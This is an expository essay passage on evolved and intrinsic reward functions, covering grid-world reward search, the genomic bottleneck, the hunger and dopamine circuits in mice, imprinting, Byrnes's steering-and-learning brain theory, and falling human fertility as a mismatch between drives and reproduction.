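The advantage of an indirect reward depends on the specific limitation of the learner that it compensates for. In the box environment, the main limitation was the time available to learn. Singh and colleagues say that an agent rewarded for fitness alone would learn the best behaviour if its life were long enough, its environment didn't change, and its learning method and its picture of the situation were adequate. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels, whose agent needed no drive if it interpreted its information correctly. Even under the conditions Singh and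 colleagues describe, an agent that learned faster would have eaten more while it was learning, and fitness is measured over the whole life.

A longer life would not help the bird, because its plans are correct according to its model and still take it back to the same corridor. It needs either a better memory or a reward that makes it act against its own predictions about food.

This distinguishes the rewards in these experiments from what engineers call shaping rewards, which are temporary hints that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that adding shaping rewards is equivalent to starting the agent with different estimates, so their influence fades as the agent learns. In the box experiment, a hint that boxes were worth opening would have to last through 10,000 steps without food. For the bird, no such hint could be enough, because the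 problem is the behaviour that its model ranks best, and a hint wouldn't change which behaviour that is.

The experiments also support a division of labour between the outer search and each agent's own learning, much like Rayo and Robson's distinction between lasting and local facts. The outer search penalizes thirst because water is necessary everywhere, but each agent has to learn where the water is because its location varies.

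### From grid worlds to curious animals

Exploring seems to be rewarding in itself, although psychologists once tried to explain curiosity as something animals learn. In Clark Hull's drive theory, a need such as hunger motivates an animal directly, and other things become rewarding when the animal experiences them as that need is satisfied. But under some conditions hungry rats explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. The chance to explore also stays rewarding without further pairing with food, whereas learned rewards lose their effect once the pairing stops.

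Singh and colleagues conclude that selection produced curiosity because it helped animals reproduce, and that curiosity differs from hunger only in helping less directly. Their simulations make this explanation more plausible, because a search that scored rewards only by how many meals the agent ate selected rewards for opening empty boxes and for doing something new. The simulations also show that such a reward can help even when the agent's beliefs about food are wrong.

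These experiments are much weaker evidence about which drives a real animal has. The researchers supplied the ingredients of every reward function, and they included the measure of how recently the bird had done something because they expected it to help. Their search compared reward functions within a range set in advance, while natural selection has to work with whatever changes mutations make to an existing nervous system. The simulated animals had no rivals, predators or mates, and their fitness was the amount they ate.

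The experiments also kept the learner fixed. In nature, selection can improve memory as well as add drives. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked would have less need for a drive to seek novelty, and the experiments do not show which of the two changes is more likely to evolve. They also leave out the disadvantages of both, although a better memory might require more brain tissue and seeking novelty can expose an animal to predators.

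### Letting reward functions evolve

Testing every candidate reward function is practical only when the reward depends on very few things. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used genetic programming, in which a computer repeatedly changes and recombines the short programs that score best. Each program calculated a reward in the environment with food and water.

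The evolved programs that used only hunger and thirst beat the best reward function from the earlier search, partly because they could use any number and not just those on a fixed list. Adding the agent's position made the evolved reward slightly better. It also gave the search many more possibilities to consider, but this search lagged behind the one without position only until about the tenth generation. Niekum also added up to four irrelevant random numbers, which slowed progress relatively little. This answers part of the objection to exhaustive search, since variation and selection found a good drive and mostly ignored useless information. But the environment was the same small grid, so the result does not establish that the method would work with the thousands of signals that reach a real brain.

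In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) identify three conditions that favour searching for a reward function: agents face a range of environments, the environments change, and the agents' lives are short. Animals ordinarily live under these conditions too.

In all these experiments, the experimenters defined fitness and calculated it. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) had already let fitness arise from survival and reproduction in a simulated world. Each organism inherited two neural networks. One scored the organism's situation and stayed the same for life. The other chose actions, and the organism adjusted it during life to reach situations that the first network scored higher. If the first network scored danger highly, the organism would learn to seek danger and probably leave no descendants.

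Populations that could both learn and evolve were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations that could do only one. Ackley and Littman also followed one successful population far beyond the original time limit, until it died out. This population showed the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that organisms first had to learn later becomes innate. It also showed shielding, in which one part of an organism works so well that selection does not remove faults in another part. An inherited judgement can therefore deteriorate while the organisms with it are still doing well.

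Singh and colleagues distinguish their own work from Ackley and Littman's, whose first network rates whole situations, much as a learned estimate of future reward does. Evolution therefore has to supply judgements that an agent with a good reward function could learn for itself.

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a 2025 paper, objects that several simulations of brain evolution copy learned connections directly from parent to offspring, which real parents do not do. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem because each of their agents starts learning from scratch.

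### Searching for the learning rule

More recent work lets the outer search change how an agent learns as well as what it finds rewarding. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes methods that adjust an agent's loss or learning algorithm by testing the results on a further objective. The reward function can then store what many tasks have in common, so the agent doesn't have to learn it again each time. Most of these methods evaluate the outer search with an independent measure of performance. Without one, the search could give every outcome the highest possible reward.

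Junhyuk Oh and colleagues applied the idea on a large scale in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025. Their outer search used the experience of many agents in many complex environments to find a rule for updating an agent's behaviour and predictions. The rule outperformed all existing rules on a standard set of Atari games. It also outperformed several leading methods on harder tests that were not used in the search.

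This result makes it more plausible that a search over learners can work outside toy problems. It does not show that indirect rewards would be equally useful there, because the agents still learned from rewards their environments supplied. Singh and colleagues held the learning rule fixed and changed the reward, Oh and colleagues did roughly the opposite, and evolution could change both.

### Agents that choose their own goals

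In the grid experiments, an agent keeps one reward function for life. People take up new goals all the time, including ones that no ancestor could have had, such as visiting more pubs than anyone else. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) suggest that something like natural selection might operate among patterns of activity within one brain, and that some of these patterns could serve as reward functions. They acknowledge that such mechanisms are hypothetical.

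Gershman proposes a rule by which an agent could select goals for itself. For each goal *g*, the agent considers

U_g = V_g − V̂_g

*V_g* is the future reward that the agent's behaviour would actually bring if it adopted the goal, counting only arrival at the goal as rewarding. *V̂_g* is the agent's current estimate of that reward. The difference is the expected prediction error, or how pleasantly the agent can expect to be surprised. In a fuller version, the agent also gives some weight, α, to the value itself (this α is not the learning rate):

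αV_g + (1 − α)U_g

With invented values and a weight of 0.2, three goals would compare as follows:

| Goal | Actual value | Estimated value | Expected surprise | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A maze the agent has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| A maze it is about to learn | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| A maze with no exit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximized only value would repeat the first maze forever. Gershman's agent prefers the second maze, and moves on once its estimate of that maze's value has risen to match the actual value. It also gains nothing by labeling everything as rewarding, because it would come to expect those rewards and the surprise would disappear. But an agent doesn't know the actual value in advance, so it has to predict which goals will surprise it.

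Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, and most took one within easy reach. Children invited to play a game to get the pencil tended to choose one they had to jump for. Gershman suggests that jumping teaches children more about their own abilities because they are less sure how it will turn out.

Other evidence is more ambiguous. Some people at risk of Huntington's disease avoid genetic testing, which Gershman explains by supposing that people overestimate their prospects. Pigeons will give up half their food to get an early signal of whether food is coming, which he explains by supposing that pigeons underestimate theirs. There is independent evidence that people are optimistic, but the pigeons' pessimism is a hypothesis he introduces to explain their choices. He also says that the proposal is not yet a fully worked-out algorithm, and that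 new experiments are needed to test whether it predicts the goals people choose.

Gershman thinks natural selection reasonably explains where intelligence came from but doesn't help much in finding the principles by which intelligence works. Selection still limits which goals an agent can enjoy. As he notes, an animal that enjoyed falling off cliffs would not survive for long. In the framework of Singh and colleagues, a taste for pleasant surprises is one more candidate reward, and an outer search could compare it with rewards based on hunger, thirst and novelty by counting how often agents with each reward eat.

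## How a small genome builds a brain that learns and wants

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a computer wrote each reward function directly into an agent that could already learn. Natural selection can only change genes, and the genes have to direct the growth of the whole brain from a single cell, including its drives and its ability to learn.

### More connections than a genome can list

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. At two bits each, it can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits. A list of the target of every synapse would therefore need

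10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 580,000 times what the genome can hold, and the list would still leave out the strength of each connection.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He puts it at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly above what his own figures give. Very small nervous systems don't have this problem. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table with one bit for every possible pair of them would take about 91,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million. Zador concludes that in larger brains the genome has to encode rules for wiring. A rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours would wire a grid of any size. Real brains use richer rules. For example, growing nerve fibres follow chemical markers on the cells they meet, and developing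 tissue can repeat the same small circuit many times.

The calculation shows that the genome cannot list every connection, but it does not measure how much of the brain's wiring is innate. Many of those 100 trillion details probably make no difference to behaviour, and experience changes many others. A short set of rules might produce a brain that can do almost nothing at birth, or one that can already hunt.

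Zador thinks most animals are closer to the second case. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by another species still digs like its biological parents. All else being equal, a species that performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth will outcompete one that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. Learning is still worth the delay for local facts, such as where the fruit trees are.

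Zador also suggests that a small genome may be an advantage, because only fairly general wiring rules fit into it. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so ours could have been larger. That comparison is weak, since most of the extra DNA in lungfish is repeated sequences that probably have nothing to do with wiring. A genome of any length can hold only as much functional information as selection can add and maintain.

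*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares the genome to a generative model, a compressed description that development expands into an organism. The comparison helps explain why most traits depend on many genes. It also corrects the common picture of the genome as a blueprint, in which each part corresponds to a part of the body.

### Compressing a neural network

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a short set of rules could specify a network that works before it has learned anything. The study used two artificial neural networks. The larger one performed a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and the smaller one acted as its genome. Each neuron in the larger network had a label of ten binary digits, which stood for the presence or absence of ten molecular markers. The smaller network took the labels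 of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them.

The researchers first trained the large network briefly on its task. They then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. It could only approximate them because it had far fewer parameters, and this approximation became the large network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds, the large digit-recognising network had connections that worked well and could be generated from a short description, the small network's parameters.

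| Task | Compression | Correct before any training | Correct after full training without compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

A network with random connections gets about 10 percent right on either task. In the first row, 1,973 parameters replace 636,010. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had captured their arrangement and not just their typical strengths. Compression worked even better for a network that played the video game *BeamRider*. Compressed about 3,500 times, it did almost as well in its first games as a fully trained player.

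These figures are still far below 580,000, but Shuvaev and colleagues argue that larger networks leave more room for compression. Giving each neuron a unique label takes 10 binary digits in a network of 1,000 neurons and only 37 in a network of 86 billion. The smallest possible genome network grows with the length of the labels, not with the number of connections. Nobody has shown that such a short description could produce useful behaviour in a network the size of a brain.

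The researchers also expected compression to preserve whatever is useful across tasks, but the results were mixed. Connections generated for digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothing. But rules for the first layer of the photograph network did help with pictures of house numbers. A network that started with them reached 50 percent accuracy in 3.2 passes through the training data, compared with 4.8 when the researchers copied the original layer. In another test, they rewarded a simulated cheetah for running fast. Without compression, it often learned to tumble or slide on its back. Compressed versions ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

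Unlike in evolution, what the large network learns goes back into the small one, as though a parent's experience could rewrite its genes. Both networks also learn by gradient descent. The experiment therefore shows that short descriptions of capable networks exist, but not that mutation and selection would find them. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version in which the rules set probabilities for connection strengths instead of fixed values. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that generated connections stay simple as a network adds parts for new tasks, while directly trained connections become markedly more complex in the newest parts.

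### Hunger, from genes to behaviour

Drives have to grow from the same kind of instructions. Researchers have studied hunger in particular detail in mice, where it depends largely on a small group of cells in the hypothalamus called AgRP neurons. These cells are named after agouti-related protein, one of several substances they release to inhibit other neurons.

Genes that are active in AgRP neurons produce receptors for hormones that reflect the state of the body. Fat cells release leptin, which makes the neurons less active, according to *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states*. An empty stomach releases ghrelin, which makes them more active. Signals from the gut act faster than leptin. Beutler, Chen and colleagues infused nutrients into the stomachs of awake mice and found that this rapidly inhibited AgRP neurons in proportion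 to the calories, whether they came from fat, sugar or protein. Leptin had no immediate effect.

The genes in this chain specify receptors, signalling molecules and connections between cells. None of them describes a seed or a piece of cheese, yet switching on AGRP neurons makes a mouse look for food and eat it. *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) reports that activating only 800 of these neurons with light made mice eat voraciously within minutes.

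Krashes, Koda and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice*, used a virus to give AgRP neurons an artificial receptor, so that an otherwise inactive drug would activate them. They gave the drug to well-fed mice in the daytime, when mice eat little, and the mice ate nearly four times as much as controls in the next half hour. The researchers also had mice poke their noses into a device to earn pellets. The first pellet took one poke, the second four, the third seven, and so on. Well-fed mice on the drug kept poking for about as long as mice that had fasted for a day. When the cage contained no food, mice on the drug searched and dug for hours. When the researchers used a second artificial receptor to inhibit the neurons, mice ate less at the start of the night, when they normally eat most.

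AgRP neurons can therefore cause hungry behaviour, but it is less clear how much hunger depends on them. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that adult mice stop eating and starve after researchers destroy these neurons, while mice that lose them as newborns eat almost normally. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* notes that some studies find no such effect even in adults. Deleting the gene for agouti-related protein also has no obvious effect on feeding. Hunger depends on many genes and on how the circuit develops.

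### How hunger teaches an animal what to seek

A hungry mouse also has to learn what is edible and where to find it. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) proposes that mice learn from hunger because it is unpleasant. Mice avoided activation of their AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, and came to prefer flavours and places they experienced while researchers inhibited these neurons. If food normally inhibits the neurons too, a mouse will learn to like whatever relieved its hunger. Mice also learned to avoid cues associated with the activation of thirst neurons. The penalty for thirst in Singh and colleagues' grid world worked similarly.

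But relief from hunger cannot easily explain a whole meal. The sight or smell of food inhibits AgRP neurons within seconds, often before the first bite, so a mouse would have little hunger left to relieve by eating. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) activated the neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then stopped and gave the mice food. The mice ate nearly as much as they would have after a night without food. Even one minute of activation raised intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. Chen and colleagues conclude that AgRP neurons leave behind a lasting change that makes food more rewarding. They also found that activity in the neurons was itself reinforcing, which seems to contradict the finding that mice avoid it.

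### Dopamine and prediction errors

Part of the explanation may lie in dopamine, a chemical that some neurons in the midbrain release onto regions involved in learning and motivation. In an influential theory, its release signals a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got. The standard formula is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here δ is the prediction error and *r* is the reward at this moment. *V(now)* is the animal's estimate of the future reward that its current situation will bring, and *V(next)* is the estimate for the situation that follows. The discount factor γ and the learning rate α work as they do in Q-learning, so the animal corrects its estimate by a fraction α of the error:

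V_new(now) = V(now) + αδ

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice with a value of 1. The monkey has learned to expect only 0.4 after the light, and it expects nothing after the juice. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6. If α is 0.1, the estimate for the light rises to 0.46. More trials bring it close to 1, and the juice then causes no error. With a γ of 0.9, the formula gives these results:

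| Event | r | V(next) | V(now) | δ | Typical activity of dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Rises |
| The light comes on, after learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | Rises |
| Juice follows the light as expected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| No juice follows the light | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Falls |

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described this match in 1997. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons in those macaque recordings fitted the pattern. Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. A rat that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light added to the tone, because the food is no surprise. When Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated dopamine neurons in this situation, the rats did learn about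 the light.

Dudhabhate and Costa call the basic finding one of the most replicated in neuroscience, but many dopamine neurons do not fit it. Some have quite different activity patterns, depending on which brain region they connect to. In some tasks, dopamine also rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the standard model predicts no error. Changing how the model assigns value to being close to a goal can reproduce this rise.

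Another group of researchers thinks the prediction-error theory itself is wrong. In their model, called ANCCR, an animal that gets a reward looks back for events that reliably came before it, and dopamine signals that something is a likely cause worth learning about. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that ramps depend on the time between trials, which the prediction-error theory gives no clear reason to expect. In ANCCR, animals also learn more from each reward when rewards are rare. With the best-fitting values in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, each reward would move a learned association about 1.2 percent of the way to its new value if rewards came every minute, and about 11 percent if they came every ten minutes.

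Other results seem to favour prediction errors. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken an animal's response to a cue more when they come unannounced than when another cue announces them, and took this as evidence against ANCCR. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues in response that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly equivalent, which would protect the original cue's association with the reward when the extra rewards are announced. Both sides accept that dopamine helps animals learn from rewards but disagree about how it assigns credit for them, and neither theory explains why juice is rewarding in the first place.

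The hunger circuit is part of what makes an animal want food. In a preprint, *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) found that activating AgRP neurons greatly increased the dopamine response to food but did not raise average dopamine levels when nothing else was happening. It also reduced the response to cocaine. The response to an unfamiliar chocolate-flavoured pellet was modest at first and grew much larger with experience. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons only while mice were approaching food, the mice approached just as often but ate less.

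Bacharach and colleagues argue that this reconciles the earlier findings, because hunger can be unpleasant and also make eating more rewarding. This is plausible but does not fully explain why mice in Chen and colleagues' experiments found activation reinforcing. Still, it is fairly clear that inherited circuits make food matter when energy is low, and that experience determines which foods the mouse seeks.

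### Recognising a parent

A newly hatched chick needs to stay near its mother, but its genes cannot contain a description of one particular hen. Chicks rely instead on filial imprinting, in which a young bird learns the appearance of a conspicuous object soon after hatching and then follows it. Konrad Lorenz made imprinting famous in the 1930s with goslings that followed him. In a laboratory, chicks will imprint on a moving red box.

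Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues found in the 1980s that chicks start with some preferences about what to approach. Chicks raised in the dark tended to approach a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild relative of the chicken, rather than one whose parts the researchers had jumbled. The preference was crude. It depended on the head and neck, and a stuffed duck or even a polecat attracted the chicks about as well.

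This inborn preference and the learned one depend on different parts of the brain. After damage to one region of the forebrain, chicks no longer preferred a red box they had imprinted on and could not distinguish a familiar fowl from an unfamiliar one, but they still tended to approach fowl.

The first large thing with a head and neck that a chick sees near its nest is usually its mother. An inborn preference for this shape directs the chick's attention to her, and learning adds the details that distinguish her from other hens. Genes therefore need to supply only a rough outline and a period for learning. Parents can learn to recognise their young in a similar way. A ewe learns her lamb's smell in the first few hours after giving birth, which prepares her brain to form the bond, and she then rejects other lambs.

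People may start from similarly crude preferences. Zador notes that human infants can discriminate faces soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them at first sight. Infants still have to learn which face belongs to whom. A parent's love for their daughter can therefore be an evolved drive even though no gene encodes who she is.

### A learning part and a steering part

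Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, extends this arrangement to the whole brain. In his theory, which Adam Marblestone sets out in the magazine Asterisk, the brain has a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, begins with little useful knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, changes much less during life. Its circuits produce innate reflexes and the reward signals that determine what the learning part is trained to do.

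The steering part has its own crude senses. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, quickly detects movement, faces and threats, so the steering part can react before the cortex has learned what a face is. It has no concept of a scientist, yet people can feel deeply ashamed of a mistake in front of one they admire. Byrnes had to explain how fixed circuits could attach a reward or penalty to an idea that did not exist when the circuits formed.

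Byrnes's answer is a set of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict one reaction of the steering part from the activity of many neurons in the learning part. It strengthens inputs that help the prediction and weakens the others. Byrnes uses laughter as an example. Circuits in the hypothalamus make a baby laugh when there are slight signs of danger but no real threat, as in tickling or peekaboo. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of activity come before the laugh. As the child's understanding grows, those patterns come to include more abstract kinds of harmless threat, and eventually a joke can trigger the same reaction without the hypothalamus having to understand it.

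Songbirds provide some evidence that rewards can depend on learned content. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came closer to the memorised version than expected. The bird's genes could not have specified that version, because it depends on which older bird the young one heard. When the bird sings to a potential mate, this dopamine response weakens.

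There is also evidence that brains use many separate teaching signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which connect to different compartments of a learning centre. Marblestone proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, or losses, each of which trains part of the cortex on something the animal needs to learn. Byrnes suggests that people may have hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, each with its own training signal.

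A 2023 study of mice found that a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone sees this as a sign that evolution put much of the brain's species-specific detail into the steering part. The finding fits the theory, but some of those cell types may have accumulated without any benefit, as other biological parts do. Marblestone says in Asterisk that the theory's details are far from validated and that testing them would probably require large brain-mapping projects.

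Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who study how AI systems might acquire values, give learning a larger role. They argue that the genome cannot specify a reward for everything people come to care about, because it cannot specify in advance where a brain will store the concepts it learns. In their view, simple inborn rewards reinforce certain thoughts and actions in certain situations, and a person's values form from what those experiences have in common. These values can then outweigh pleasure. Most people, for example, would refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure if it also killed someone they loved.

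The argument that genes cannot contain a finished concept of one's family is convincing, but the inborn rewards need not be simple or few. The chick's preference for heads and necks shows that a genome can specify a reward for roughly the right thing without containing the concept. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mouse has company again. If people have similar circuits, their attachment to others has a more specific inborn source than rewards for food and warmth.

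### Specialised modules or general learning

Byrnes's account of a general learning part of the brain has a lot in common with Tooby and Cosmides's account of many specialised mechanisms. Neither side denies that people have inborn motives, and an inherited mechanism can need a great deal of experience to develop. They disagree mainly about whether evolution also shaped separate machinery for reasoning about each kind of problem, or whether a general learner acquires these skills because inborn signals direct its attention and rewards.

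The genomic bottleneck does not show whether particular behaviours and values are innate or learned. The genome is too small to hold a detailed wiring list for every module, but Shuvaev and colleagues used fewer than 2,000 parameters to specify a network that recognised digits before training. Zador uses the bottleneck to argue that much behaviour is innate, while Turner and Pope use the genome's limits to argue that values are learned.

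A region of the adult brain that specialises in one task is weak evidence of an inherited module, because learning can also create specialised regions. Literate adults have a region that responds strongly to written words, although reading is not an adaptation. Such learning may build on older abilities to recognise shapes. Damage to the fusiform face area permanently impairs face recognition, but that alone does not show that the area's specialisation is inherited.

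Depriving an animal of the relevant experience is more informative. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues reported in 2017 that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face-selective regions in the cortex. The monkeys looked mostly at hands, which they had seen. This counts against a face module that develops without experience, and it is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that monkeys raised this way prefer faces when they first see them. Monkeys may have an inborn preference for faces that arises outside the cortex but is too weak to show in every test.

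Mriganka Sur and his colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. It developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use it to respond to light. The cells were arranged in a less orderly way than in a normal visual cortex, so the two regions were not completely interchangeable. Zador also reports that visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring, with some differences. These findings support the idea that the sensory cortex is largely a general learner, but they provide little evidence about reasoning or social life.

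The deer mice are the clearest evidence on the other side, because foster care did not change how they dug. Byrnes can assign such behaviour to the steering part, so his theory is compatible with a great deal of innate skill. To distinguish it from the modular view, researchers would need to find out whether the inherited differences between species lie mainly in the circuits that reward and trigger digging or also in the cortex that plans it. For human motives such as guilt or the wish for status, the equivalent experiment would mean raising children without normal company, so the evidence has to come from differences between cultures, people with unusual genes or brain injuries, and other animals.

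## How well human drives still serve reproduction

Selection gave people drives for proxies such as food and sex because no animal can calculate which of its acts will produce the most offspring. When people change the conditions that linked a proxy to reproduction, they keep the drive, but pursuing the proxy may no longer lead to children.

### The taste for sugar and fat

For most of human history, sweetness was a good guide to food. Ripe fruit and honey taste sweet and supply energy, and fat supplies more than twice as much energy per gram as sugar. People who ate plenty of sugar and fat when they could had reserves when food ran short. Factories now produce both cheaply all year, and people with the same inherited tastes often eat more of them than they need. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) calls the human taste for sugar an adaptation "whether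 or not it is currently adaptive".

This account is plausible, but each step needs evidence. Newborn babies drink more sugar water when it is sweeter, before they have had much chance to learn that sugar supplies energy. The taste for sugar can disappear when it stops being useful, as it seems to have done in cats. In 2005, Xia Li and colleagues found that cats have a defective copy of a gene that mammals need to make the receptor for sweetness. Cats ignore sugar, and because they live on meat, losing the receptor would have done their ancestors little harm. In animals that eat fruit, selection has presumably removed such mutations.

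Modern food also appears to affect appetite in unusual ways. In 2018, Alexandra DiFeliceantonio, Dana Small and colleagues found that people bid more money for snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for snacks with the same calories that were high in only one, even when they liked the snacks equally. Hardly any wild foods are high in both. In 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues housed 20 adults in a clinic and let them eat as much as they wanted. The volunteers ate about 500 kilocalories a day more during two weeks of highly processed food than during two weeks of unprocessed food. The researchers had matched the sugar and fat in the meals offered, so a taste for sugar and fat cannot fully explain the overeating.

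Symons thinks fast food may reveal more about human appetite than hunter-gatherer diets do, because a new environment acts as a natural experiment. He makes the same point about tobacco and cannabis, which had only recently reached the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half of Efe men and a third of women smoked. The anthropologist Robert Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back, all for a supply that lasted 12 hours. Men who smoked had fewer possessions, and men with fewer possessions were less likely to find wives.

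The taste for sugar no longer matches what the body needs, but it is less clear that this mismatch reduces reproduction. Obesity can make it harder to conceive, though diabetes and heart disease usually appear after people have had their children.

### Sex without conception

Sex used to lead to pregnancy often enough that our ancestors did not have to want a baby to have one. Contraception prevents pregnancy without removing the desire for sex, so a couple can now have sex for 30 years and have two children or none.

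In 1993, Daniel Pérusse published a survey of men in Montreal that compared their sexual behaviour with the number of children they had. Men of higher status did not have more children, but they reported more sexual activity. Pérusse estimated from these reports that they would have fathered more children than men of lower status if nobody had used contraception. This is what one would expect if the drives for status and sex still work but no longer lead to more children. The study relies on the men's own reports, and some men may have exaggerated.

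Access to birth control affects how many children people have. In 1977, health workers in the Matlab area of Bangladesh began bringing contraceptives to women's homes in some villages but not others. By 1996, fertility was about 15 percent lower in the villages they visited. The change was larger in Romania, where the government banned most abortions in late 1966, when modern contraceptives were scarce. The fertility rate rose from 1.9 births per woman to 3.7 within a year, then fell again as couples found other ways to avoid births.

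Romanians' sexual behaviour would have produced more children than they wanted, and they went to some trouble to prevent this. They had not suddenly begun to want twice as many children. Contraception therefore lowers fertility only because many people's wish for another child is weaker than their reasons against having one. While sex reliably led to pregnancy, there was probably little selection for a strong separate desire to conceive, although parents did need to love their children once they had them.

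### How far fertility has fallen

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she gave birth at each age at the current rate for women of that age. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the global rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. These are still the latest official figures because the next edition has been delayed until 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) gives a rate of around 5 in the 1960s and projects 1.8 for 2100.

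A population with low mortality and no migration needs about 2.1 births per woman to stay the same size. More than two-thirds of the world's people live in countries with a fertility rate below that level. In China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine, the rate is below 1.0.

Global fertility may already be below replacement. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports a 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They adjusted the United Nations estimate for recent birth registrations in countries such as Egypt and Mexico, and calculated a global rate of at most 2.19 children per woman in 2026. They put replacement at about 2.20, because rates of early death and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. They acknowledge that the difference is well within the possible error, but the long-term trend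 is downward in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they analyzed.

*The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) reports that the number of children women have over their whole lives has not risen again in places where it has become low. Postponement does not distort this measure, so the low numbers are not just due to women having children later. Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois, in a commentary summarised in IIASA's *Is low fertility really economic threat*, also find no support in the data for the idea that fertility recovers as societies develop.

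### Why people have fewer children

Four explanations come up often, and they differ in whether they imply that an evolved drive has misfired.

| Explanation | What changes | Has a drive misfired? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower child mortality | Parents need fewer births to raise the same number of children | No |
| Cost and education | Parents spend more on each child | Only if smaller families also leave fewer descendants in the long run |
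| Status competition | People spend time and money on keeping up with others | Yes, if status no longer leads to more surviving children |
| Contraception | Couples can have sex without conceiving | Yes, for sexual desire |

Suppose parents want three children to reach adulthood. If 40 percent of children die before then, the parents need five births on average, but if 2 percent die, they need only slightly more than three. The number of surviving children is the same, so the parents' drives serve reproduction as well as before. Lower child mortality can explain much of the fall from very high birth rates, but not why people stop at one child.

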